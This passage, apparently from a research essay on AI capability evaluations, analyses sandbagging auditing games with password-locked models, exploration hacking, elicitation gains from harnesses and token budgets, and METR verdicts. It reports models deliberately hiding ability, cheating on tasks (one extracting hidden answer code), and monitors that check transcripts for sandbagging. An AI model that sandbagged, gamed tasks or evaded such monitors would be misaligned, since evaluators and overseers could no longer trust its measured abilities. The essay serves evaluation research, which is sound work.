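In all these experiments, the researchers knew that their models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability. A blue team had to find out which models were hiding ability and on which tests. It first had 160 person-hours, during which it could not train the models, and then 80 more hours, during which it could.

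Without training, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It said it was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy, but Cedar was underperforming on several tests. With training, the team identified Cedar as underperforming but still classified only two of the five models correctly. The other underperforming model, Oak, held back only on a hacking test that requires finding a hidden piece of text on a computer system.

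Both models held back on the hacking test, so we can compare them on it. With the password, Cedar scored 58% and Oak scored 41%. Dividing the published scores gives the shares in the table.

| Model and elicitation | Score | Share of gap closed | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, standard prompt | 31% | 0% | 53% |
| Cedar, trained on one solution from a science test | 48% | 63% | 83% |
| Cedar, trained on one solution from the hacking test | Above 58% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
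| Oak, standard prompt | 28% | 0% | 68% |
| Oak, prompting during the game | 36% | 62% | 88% |
| Oak, trained on one solution from another test | About 28% | About 0% | About 68% |
| Oak, trained on one solution from the hacking test | 63% | 269% | 154% |

Every recovery share is above 40%, including those for the standard prompt. At Cedar's 53%, a measured score of 20% would mean a reachable score of about 37%, which is still below the 50% threshold. The verdict would therefore have held even if the evaluators had made no special effort to elicit the capability.

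But this is mostly because the models did not hide enough. The weaker model that Cedar was meant to resemble scored 21% on the same test. Had Cedar scored that low, its recovery share with the standard prompt would have been 36%, and the verdict would have failed. One of Le and colleagues' models did hide enough. It answered 85% of questions correctly in ordinary use but only 4% when it saw signs of a test, a recovery share of about 5%. (A score of 4% on multiple-choice questions is itself suspicious, since guessing would do better.)

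### Which methods would have protected the verdict

Measured by the share of the gap closed, which is a stricter standard, training on one correct solution from the same test would have prevented a wrong verdict for both models in the table. The same training also raised Cedar above its password score on every other test where the blue team tried it. Training on a solution from a different test would have been enough for Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but it did almost nothing for Oak.

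Prompting is harder to judge. It closed 62% of Oak's gap, but that was only 8 percentage points. Cedar improved less under prompting than some models with no hidden capability. The blue team tried 16 different system prompts, including a prayer and instructions to do badly, and some of the irrelevant ones appeared to improve the models with no hidden capability. If an evaluator tries many prompts and reports the best score, that score will be partly due to chance.

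Anti-refusal training did not improve either model and lowered their scores on most tests, although it had worked for Hofstätter and colleagues. Taylor and colleagues suggest that earlier studies used training examples much closer to the test questions. Adding random noise to the models' weights helped only a little, raising scores by an average factor of 1.09 on tests where a model was underperforming. That would take Cedar from 31% to about 34% on the hacking test, closing 11% of the gap.

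These figures show how much a method can recover when someone uses it on the right test. During the game, the blue team did not have time to set up training on the hacking test, so it never saw Oak's improvement, which Taylor and colleagues measured afterwards. Evaluators who cite a high recovery share for fine-tuning would need to say whether they fine-tuned on the tasks their verdict depends on.

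The shares are also imprecise. The hacking test has 78 tasks, so if a model attempts each one once, a score of 41% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, nearly as large as Oak's whole gap of 13 points. Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate error rates from ten models and one blue team, which seems sensible. Their results are better evidence for a ranking of the methods than for a figure such as 62%.

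### When good demonstrations are not available

The best results all depended on good examples of success. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama-7B, the locked models scored higher than Llama-7B but often far below their full score, no matter how many answers were used. The researchers say this weakens the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

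Evaluators who can recognise good solutions but can't write them can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, the researchers trained it on 64 of its best answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and bug explanation. It recovered much less in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at mathematics, because it gave too few correct answers to reward.

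Reinforcement learning therefore closes less of the gap when $v$ is low, which is when the hidden ability is most likely to overturn a verdict. In the invented example, the model already solves 12 of the 60 tasks, so it would have some successes to learn from. A model that solved none might not improve at all, and evaluators could not conclude from this that it lacks the ability. A model could also deliberately avoid good answers during training so that there is nothing to reward, which researchers call exploration hacking.

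Redwood Research notes that human demonstrators have the advantage of being able to spend a week preparing an example of work that an AI agent does in five minutes. However, the best approach for a human may not be the best one for a model. In RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training such an agent to work like a person could lower its score. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that training a reasoning model on another model's solutions may harm its own style of reasoning. They add that for open-ended research, nobody may be able to produce an exemplary solution.

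### Two different upper bounds

Whether a high recovery share supports a real verdict also depends on what the verdict is meant to rule out. Redwood Research distinguishes human-bounding elicitation, which puts an upper bound on what a person could achieve by modifying the model or working with it, from generalization-bounding elicitation, which does the same for what the model might do if something in real use triggers behaviour that the test did not.

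For the first, Redwood Research suggests comparing the evaluators with the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and skill than the lone terrorists a developer might worry about. If attackers gain access to better published techniques, the evaluators do too and can run the test again. Developers can make this argument without a password-locked model because it is about labour and skill.

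Password experiments, where the password stands for whatever might unlock the behaviour in real use, are more relevant to the second purpose. But Greenblatt and colleagues say that their method tests only whether elicitation finds abilities that a prompt could reach, not gains from tools or extensive further training. A procedure could therefore recover 100% of the score a model gets with the password and still fall well short of what an attacker could get with a better scaffold.

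Redwood Research then breaks the case for fine-tuning into two claims: that a model which underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, and that training removes the underperformance that appears on the training tasks. Oak is a counterexample to the first claim, because it did not underperform on the other tests, so training on them had nothing to correct. Redwood Research gives a similar example in which a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms only on collusion, and that task is assigned to the test set, training will not reveal the problem.

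The poor results with weak demonstrations show how the second claim can fail. Redwood Research still thinks that training will often remove deliberate underperformance quickly, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule, much like "do not refuse". It makes two exceptions. Further training may be unable to draw out skills that a model acquires while working on a long task, and models may interfere with their own training, though Redwood considers this interference speculative.

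### How artificial the hidden abilities are

An ability that researchers have hidden may be easier to restore than one that nobody has yet elicited. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the tasks well when given the password, so the strong behaviour was easy to reach. They think an ordinary elicitation failure might need many more examples, and that their results are weaker evidence about such failures than about deliberate sandbagging. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later, though the total was still small.

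*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) objects that if a model gives up its hidden ability easily, a successful elicitation may show only that the ability was poorly hidden. The paper therefore builds models that are more resistant to both prompting and further training. Conversely, a model may score poorly because it has lost the ability, so researchers use the password to check that the ability is still there.

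The bias could also run the other way. The UK red team deliberately tried to defeat the blue team, whereas a competent evaluator might fix an accidental problem, such as a missing tool or a badly set token limit, within an hour. Taylor and colleagues think that models that decide for themselves to underperform could be easier to detect than the models in their study, because they might reveal the plan in their written reasoning, or harder, because they might adapt to the evaluators' methods.

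Redwood Research would count consistent results from testing elicitation on several kinds of underperformance as fairly strong evidence. Experiments already cover models that show an ability only when given a password, models instructed to fail, and models that learned through rewards to fail on tests. But every such experiment needs a full score that researchers can already obtain, so none can measure how much evaluators miss when nobody knows how to elicit an ability.

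### Whether fine-tuning teaches the skill

A recovery share above 100%, such as Oak's 154%, means that fine-tuning did more than undo the concealment. Oak scored 28% without the password and 41% with it, and fine-tuning raised its score to 63%. The model from which the red team made Oak had scored 56%. Of the 35 points Oak gained, the first 13 close the hidden gap. The next 15 bring it back to the original model's score, which suggests that the red team's changes had done some damage that the password did not undo. The last 7 may reflect better elicitation of the original model, new learning or chance. Chance is a real possibility because the procedure saves versions of the model throughout training and keeps the one that scores highest on the test.

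Models that were hiding nothing also improved. One solved example raised the score of Baobab, an honest model, by 10 percentage points on a hard science test, about as much as Cedar was hiding on that test. In the tic-tac-toe test, the computer opponent always plays the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example. Training raised most models to nearly 100% on this test, clearly by teaching them how to win. A solution to one hacking task reveals much less about the other 77.

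Evaluators can reduce the risk that training teaches the model the tested ability by using training tasks that differ from the test tasks. Redwood Research notes that a model may then underperform only on the test tasks, as Oak did. Evaluators can also train an honest model of similar ability on the same examples and see how much it gains. The blue team did this with a weaker model, which gained 10 points on one set of reasoning questions. This comparison separates concealment from ordinary improvement, but the ordinary improvement may include abilities that an attacker could draw out.

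Accidental teaching errs on the cautious side for a below-threshold verdict because it raises the measured score. Staying below the threshold after fine-tuning is therefore stronger evidence than staying below it after prompting alone. Accidental teaching is a bigger problem when someone uses the experiment to estimate how much other evaluations miss. Oak's score with the standard prompt was 68% of its score with the password but only 44% of its score after fine-tuning. The 68% figure is well above the 40% at which the invented verdict would be overturned, but 44% is only just above it. Which figure matters depends on whether the attackers can fine-tune the model.

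## Re-tests of real models: how much better elicitation has added

Evaluators cannot calculate a real model's recovery share, because no password reveals its full score. But they can test the same model twice, changing only the elicitation, and measure how much the score rises. The higher score may still be below what an attacker could reach, but readers can compare the rise with a tipping point. In the invented example, where the model solved 20% of the tasks and the threshold is 50%, they could ask how often a known change in elicitation has added 30 percentage points.

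### Judging an unknown influence by known ones

Statisticians judge unmeasured confounders in a similar way. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) gives a formal method for comparing an unmeasured confounder with measured factors. It also uses a robustness value, which, like an E-value, is the minimum strength a confounder needs to overturn a result. Strength here is a share of the variation that the measured factors leave unexplained. The comparison helps because most readers cannot tell whether 5% of that variation is a lot, but they may know whether an unmeasured factor is likely to matter more than, for example, income.

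*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Booking.com, using simulated data modelled on a real analysis. Buying an extra, such as a taxi transfer, led customers to make an estimated 0.123 more accommodation bookings later. But loyal customers might both buy more extras and book more often, and the company had not measured loyalty. A confounder that explained less than 5.4% of the remaining variation in both extras bought and later bookings could not reduce the effect to zero. If loyalty mattered as much as membership status, which the analysts had measured, the effect would still be at least 0.084.

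The real analysis also included a stronger benchmark that combined all the indirect measures of loyalty. A confounder as strong as those measures combined could have made the effect negative. The company's data scientists and experts judged this implausible and kept their conclusion.

Adapted to AI tests, the method uses a known change in elicitation as the measured factor and the resulting rise in the same model's score as the yardstick. In the invented example, if a web browser added 10 points, an untried technique would have to add three times as much to overturn the verdict.

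A measured factor can be a misleading guide to the strength of an unmeasured one. *The Risks of Informal Benchmarking* simulates a treatment that has no effect, with two equally strong confounders, one measured and one not. When a regression leaves out the unmeasured confounder, the measured one's coefficient is 0.5 instead of 1. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) notes that Cinelli and Hazlett's formal method requires the unmeasured confounder to be unrelated to the measured factors, or else uses only the part of it that is unrelated. Elicitation techniques, however, often depend on one another. A web browser may add little if the token budget is too small for the model to read the pages, and its measured gain would then be a poor guide to what a browser and a larger budget could add together.

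### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses (scaffolds) on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In the foundation's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarise long conversations (compaction). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other.

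Those two scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, changing the harness raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%, or by 36 points. At the "low" setting, the same change raised it from 17.5% to 98.0%, or by about 80 points. At the maximum setting, the run cost about $17,300 with the second harness and $26,100 with the first, so reaching the higher score would not require a larger budget.

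None of these figures is a success rate. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for each level that the model completes as

$$\left(\frac{\text{human baseline actions}}{\text{model's actions}}\right)^2$$

with a cap of 1.15. Later levels of a game count for more, and levels that the model does not complete add nothing. A score of 62.7% could therefore mean that Astra completed every level but used 26% more actions than the human baseline. It could also mean that Astra matched the baseline on levels worth 62.7% of the total and never finished the rest. In the first case, the second harness did not turn a single failure into a success. We therefore cannot add Astra's 36 points to the share of tasks that another model solved.

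Some of the gain on this benchmark does come from completing more levels. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Its score across the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and had dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the history instead of deleting messages. The company has an interest in its own models scoring well, but the foundation's results for Astra show that harnesses can make at least as large a difference when someone else runs the test.

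Prompts can also matter a good deal. In one set of optimisation tasks, an agent has to work out a hidden judge's preferences from a limited number of ratings. Using a generic prompt and regularly restarting the agent with a summary of its earlier work roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score at every budget tested. Telling the agent in the prompt that high scores were achievable helped even though it used no more ratings. Forcing the agent to continue until it had used up its ratings worked less well, because it wasted many of them just to finish. These scores are also averages on a normalised scale, not shares of tasks solved.

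### Larger token budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured success rates directly as it raised the token budgets of six models from levels typical of published evaluations to much larger ones. The average gain was 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when the budget rose from 64,000 tokens to 5 million. It was 11.7 points on FrontierMath, although that test had only 12 problems. The gains on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, were 1.3 and 0.3 points, and scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, barely changed. These average gains are all well below the 30 points needed in the invented example.

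Gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because typical budgets were already large, at up to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but does not specify whether this means 25 percentage points or a proportional increase. Readers who use these gains to judge another evaluation need to compare starting budgets, because an evaluator who allowed 1 million tokens has more reason to worry about under-elicitation than one who allowed 10 million.

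AISI also let the models submit more than one answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 9.3 points when the models had no information about whether an answer was correct, and 25.2 points when they did. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can see whether an attempt has worked, as a hacker often can. It is also close to the tipping point in the invented example, where the evaluators gave the model one attempt at each task.

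In cybersecurity, larger token budgets have made a greater difference. AISI estimates that the time horizon of the best models on narrow hacking tasks, at an 80% success rate, is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. That is a factor of seven, or 2.8 doublings. In the earlier example, where the measured horizon was one hour and the threshold was eight, the same factor would raise the horizon to seven hours, and a further 15% improvement would overturn the finding that the model is below the threshold.

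According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The post also gives a hypothetical example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million.

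### Scaffolds that made little difference

Not every change in elicitation raises the score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests whether a simple scaffold understates what models can do by comparing METR's own with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, commercial coding scaffolds that the companies have put a lot of work into. METR repeated the comparison on bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon with Claude Code than with METR's scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect if there were no difference. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%.

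METR looked for faults that might have hidden a gain. Its software had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, but raising the budget to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate of the time horizon. Some problems seemed to come from the scaffolds. With Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist, which makes sense in a product that people supervise but not in an automated test.

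These results count against the idea that a polished commercial scaffold must reveal much more ability, but they do not rule out a moderate difference. The author thinks that the scaffolds could do moderately better with minor changes, and that a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might also improve, though probably not by more than a factor of two. That is one doubling, while the time-horizon example needs three.

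### One gain on four scales

In 2024, METR published an experiment that measured the developer's improvements separately from the evaluator's. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering questions. The pretrained version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions, solved 5% of them. With the same basic scaffold, the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, along with a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes raised the score from 30% to 38%, but that gain was not statistically significant.

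The table applies both gains, and two more from AISI's experiments with repeated answers, to the invented example. AISI's before-and-after scores are calculated from the gains it reports in points and as multiples. Each of the last four columns shows what the model's score of 20% would become if better elicitation had the same effect on that scale.

| Change in elicitation | Score before and after | Same points | Same share of failures | Same odds ratio | Same ratio |
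|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of GPT-4 after pretraining | 5% to 30% | 45% | 41% | 67% | 120% |
| METR's work on scaffolds | 30% to 38% | 28% | 29% | 26% | 25% |
| Repeated answers with feedback, Humanity's Last Exam | 24% to 50% | 45% | 47% | 43% | 41% |
| Repeated answers, SWE-Bench Pro | 53% to 68% | 34% | 45% | 31% | 25% |

Whether the gain in the first row would overturn the verdict depends on how the gain is expressed. Adding 25 points, or fixing the same 26% of failures, would leave the score below 50% and the verdict unchanged, but multiplying the odds of success by 8.1, or the score by 6, would overturn it.

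Even the two reassuring figures are close to the limit. They correspond to 27 and about 25 solved tasks out of 60, and the evaluators' significance test stops rejecting at 24, so the verdict stands only if it depends on the score and not on the test. If the errors in the two scores are independent, METR's gain is 25 points plus or minus about 6, a range that includes the 30 points needed to overturn the verdict.

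### Which scale to use

The scales disagree because GPT-4 started at 5% and the invented model at 20%. When the re-test starts at a lower score than the model being evaluated, the ratio gives the highest prediction and the share of failures the lowest. The order is reversed when the re-test starts higher, as in the last row. If both start at the same score, all four scales agree. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam started at 24%, close to the invented model's 20%, and its four predictions are only 6 points apart. In this respect, it is a better comparison for the invented model than the gain from 5% to 30%. Evaluators can avoid much of the disagreement between scales by choosing re-tests that started near their own model's score.

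If no such re-test exists, they need a reason, based on how the technique works, to think that one scale will stay constant. The pretrained GPT-4 had not learned to follow instructions, which probably affected almost every task. That would favour the ratio. But the ratio predicts an impossible score of 120% for the invented model, so that model's obstacle cannot be as severe as GPT-4's.

An odds ratio of 8.1 gives a score of 67%, which is possible. That prediction would be reasonable if the evaluators had elicited their model about as badly as METR elicited the pretrained GPT-4, whose prompts METR worked on for only a day or two. This is unlikely for a model that already follows instructions and uses tools competently. A closer comparison is METR's later work on scaffolds, which added 8 points to the score of a model of that kind. Applying that gain on any of the four scales gives a predicted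 score between 25% and 29%.

Some evidence supports using percentage points when the change is a larger token budget. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised success rates on its hacking tasks by about the same number of points. Suppose the invented model gained 4 points when its budget doubled from 1 million to 2 million tokens. At that rate, gaining 30 points would take 7.5 doublings from 1 million, or a budget of about 180 million tokens. The rate could fall before then, because some models stop improving as the budget grows. AISI also found that newer models usually gain more from extra tokens, so a rate measured on an older model may be too low for a newer one.

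An evaluator can choose a scale more directly by applying one technique to several models with different starting scores and seeing which measure of its effect changes least. Astra's results at six reasoning-effort settings resemble such a test. The second harness added between 36 and 80 points, but it always closed between 95% and 99.8% of the distance to 100%. The share of failures removed will be similarly stable for any technique that raises every score to nearly 100%, so this result would not help an evaluator choose a scale for a technique with a smaller effect.

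### Compute-equivalent gain

Another way to measure an elicitation technique is by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to improve a benchmark score by as much. For instance, a new prompt has a gain of 5 if it raises a model's score as much as using five times the pretraining compute would.

Epoch AI's *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), which summarizes a paper by Davidson and colleagues, reports gains from five kinds of technique: tools, prompts, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, and better fine-tuning data. Most gains were equivalent to training the model with 5 to 30 times as much compute. The one-time cost of a technique was always less than 10% of the cost of pretraining and often less than 0.1%, although some techniques made the model up to about 100 times as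 expensive to run.

METR used a rougher version of this unit. With METR's most elaborate scaffold, switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 raised the score about as much as OpenAI's post-training had raised GPT-4's score.

These factors can be compared across benchmarks with different scoring rules, so they are useful when the available re-tests do not report success rates. But to apply them to a verdict, evaluators need to know how much scores on their own test rise with pretraining. Suppose ten times as much pretraining adds 15 points in the invented example. A factor of 5 would then add about 10 points, and a factor of 30 would add about 22, bringing the score to 42%, still below the threshold. It would take a factor of 100 to overturn the verdict. If ten times the pretraining added 25 points instead, a factor of 16 would be enough.

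Evaluators may not have a family of similar models from which to estimate that slope, but they can more easily vary how much computation a model uses during the test. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the non-profit research institute MIRI, estimates how much run-time computation can substitute for training computation. A model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much at run time to perform equally well. At that rate, using 100 times the run-time computation has about the same effect as using 27 times the training computation. The paper also finds that the rate varies between tasks and that performance stops improving beyond a certain number of tokens, so run-time computation cannot replace training indefinitely.

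### Published gains and untried techniques

Readers are more likely to hear about large gains than small ones. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites a score of 99.9% as evidence that the model has saturated ARC-AGI-3. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was between this score and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol was tested with the standard harness and Astra with a better one, so the comparison combines the effects of a better model and a better harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

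The same article quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who criticise companies for repeating evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gives a more innocent explanation, that test settings often change in the final hours before a launch. Either way, the best of many results is partly due to chance, as with the UK blue team's prompts. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with any of 20 scaffolds, and a researcher tests each scaffold on a separate set of 60 similar tasks. The best scaffold would score about 30% on average, a 10-point gain due entirely to chance.

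Selection can also hide gains, because a developer has good reason to look for a better harness when its model does badly at puzzle games, but less reason when a low score lets it release a model without stronger safeguards. Publishing every attempt would reduce the bias in both directions. METR's comparison of scaffolds is a useful example because it reports a null result. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* asks researchers to report both negative and positive results, but only within the institute.

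Using the largest published gain as a yardstick is cautious if the untried technique resembles the published ones, but a different technique could add more, and a newer model could gain more from the same technique. OpenAI published Sol's rise from 13.3% to 38.3% about five weeks before Astra's results appeared. A reader who knew Astra's standard score of 62.7% could have used Sol's gain to predict how much similar changes would raise it. Adding the same 25 points gives 88%, applying the same odds ratio gives 87%, and closing the same share of the distance to 100% gives 73%. Multiplying by the same ratio gives 181%, which is impossible. Astra scored 98.6% at the maximum setting, so the three possible predictions were all too low. The two tests used different sets of games, which may explain part of the difference.

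A small gain is also weak evidence of a limit. METR's best scaffold for GPT-4 added only 8 points despite considerable effort, which METR took as tentative evidence that large improvements are hard to achieve once a developer has trained a model well for such tasks. But METR had tried only some of the obvious techniques, lacked full access to the model's weights, and still expected substantial room for improvement.

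## Published below-threshold verdicts, reworked

Readers need a measured score and a threshold on the same scale to compare a published verdict with the gains that better elicitation has produced elsewhere. Evaluators usually publish a score, but the threshold is harder to find because developers often state it only in words. Some verdicts also hardly depend on a test score.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

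In November 2025, METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, for two dangers: that AI would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and that AI systems would acquire and defend the resources they need to run independently of people ("rogue replication"). METR concluded that both were unlikely, from this model or from OpenAI's further development over the next six months, as long as progress stayed on trend.

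The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR projected this forward using the pace of past progress. It shifted the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI already had similar models in-house, and took the 97.5th percentile of the results as the worst case, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most such projections would stay below 20 hours, and that even 20 hours was too low for either danger to become catastrophic.

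The threshold is therefore above 20 hours, which is enough to calculate a minimum for the tipping point. The table divides 20 hours by several of METR's figures.

| Starting point | 50% time horizon | Factor needed to reach 20 hours | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured horizon | 2 h 42 min | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| Without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Without those tasks, and with cheating counted as success | 5 h 15 min | 3.8 | 1.9 |
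| Upper confidence limit of the measured horizon | 5 h 50 min | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Worst-case projection for April 2026 | 13 h 25 min | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Under-elicitation would overturn the verdict on the model METR tested only if it had led evaluators to understate the model's horizon by a factor of more than 7.4. But the verdict also covers the following six months, where the margin is much smaller. The measured horizon is 2.9 doublings short of 20 hours, and future progress and statistical uncertainty account for 2.3 of those in the projection. That leaves 0.6 doublings for under-elicitation, if evaluators would understate the later models' horizons by the same factor.

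How worrying this is depends on the horizon at which the dangers would begin, which METR did not give. The projection would reach a threshold of 40 hours at a factor of 3, and one of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, at a factor of 12.

METR looked for ways it might have underestimated the model. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple one that compacts long histories. Both seemed to do worse than METR's own scaffold, although METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. With Codex, the estimated horizon was below an hour. These checks make a factor of 7.4 look implausible, but a factor of 1.5 is harder to exclude. In METR's later comparison of scaffolds, the author thought a version of GPT-5 specialised for Codex might improve by up to a factor of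 two. The same gain here would raise the projection to about 27 hours.

OpenAI also assured METR that it had shared any techniques or internal tools known to "drastically improve performance". METR did not verify this independently. The assurance could be true even if OpenAI withheld a technique that lengthened the time horizon by 50%, since few people would call that drastic.

METR found the seven faulty tasks in the table by reading failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some tasks assumed tools that the agent lacked, and others had ambiguous instructions. Removing them raised the new model's horizon by about 28%, though METR points out that examining only failures biases the result. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same percentage, which METR took as a sign that it was not underestimating the new model relative to the old one. An error shared by both models does not affect the claim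 that progress was on trend, but it weakens the claim that the new model's horizon is below 20 hours.

METR also found 14 runs, about 4% of those it checked, in which the model had cheated, and it scored them as failures. If it had counted them as successes and removed the faulty tasks, the horizon would have been 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR said "still seems far from concerning". That is true of the model itself, but the same correction would bring the projection to about 26 hours. This is an extreme case, because counting every cheating run as a success overstates the model's ability, but it shows how much a few runs can matter when the test has few long tasks.

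Two other tasks test the 20-hour figure directly, because each would take a skilled programmer longer than that. The model failed all ten attempts, five on each task, though the earlier version made some of them. If the attempts were independent, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate would be 26%, well below the 50% that defines the horizon. If they count as only two observations, one for each task, the upper limit is 78%, too high to rule out a 50% success rate. METR was building more tasks of this length.

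To check for sandbagging, METR had another model read transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning. It flagged seven, and human reviewers judged them all false alarms. METR had earlier found that this monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, which is one of the few published positive controls of the kind Kaur recommends. If the monitor would miss the same signs in every transcript, the whole search counts as one trial, and finding nothing divides the odds of sandbagging by about five. That assumes real sandbagging would be as visible as the artificial kind. METR describes its evidence on this point as weak.

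METR has found that agents do worse in messy real-world settings than on benchmarks like its own, which favours the verdict. In its study of experienced open-source developers, for example, early-2025 models gave little or no productivity benefit, although they had horizons of about an hour. METR therefore treats the measured horizon as a rough upper bound on practical ability. The weaker real-world performance could offset an elicitation gap of 1.5 or more, but METR does not estimate how large the difference is.

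### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) concluded that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had given METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning, along with a guide to setting up Codex.

METR could not reliably estimate Sol's time horizon because it detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways, which match three treatments of missing outcomes in a clinical trial. Here, the missing outcome is what an honest attempt would have achieved.

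| Treatment of cheating runs | What it assumes about honest attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | All would have failed | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | They would have gone as well as other runs on tasks of similar length | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | All would have succeeded | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting the cheating runs as successes raised the horizon by a factor of only 1.4.

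A tipping point calculated from these figures would mean very little. Suppose the threshold were 40 hours. With cheating runs counted as failures, the horizon would have to be 3.5 times as long to reach it, but the confidence interval already extends to 40 hours. With those runs discarded, the estimate is above the threshold even without better elicitation. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

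METR instead based its verdict on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, from which it concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research. Calculating a tipping point for that argument requires knowing where the Critical threshold lies on some measured scale and how far below it the best existing models are. METR's summary gives neither number. If evaluators have underestimated all the leading models, Sol may be closer to the threshold than it seems, even if it is no better than its rivals.

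Better elicitation could narrow the range. METR thinks the prompts in a scaffold and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators could close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, so that they observe the outcomes instead of assuming them. An ordinary user who wanted working software would also want to stop the model from cheating.

If evaluators cannot rerun a test, they can at least check whether the verdict depends on the scoring rule. Qin and Tong (2026) do this in *What Does an Evaluation License?* by applying identification bounds to scoring rules. They keep the recorded results fixed, list the defensible ways to score them, and see how each one answers a stated question. If all the answers agree, the data settle the question.

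One of Qin and Tong's examples is AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an AI agent. Under five rules for scoring the same attacks, the success rate against Gemini 2.0 ranges from 14% to 67%, while the rate against Claude 3.5 never exceeds 4%. If a verdict required a rate below 25%, Claude would pass under all five rules. Gemini would pass under the two rules Qin and Tong accept for their main analysis, but fail under the three they consider disputed. Similarly, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's measured horizon stays below 20 hours however METR treats cheating and faulty tasks, but Sol's reaches at least 20 hours under some treatments.

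The difficulty may grow. Drawing on METR's later evaluations of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Verdicts based on comparison with another model

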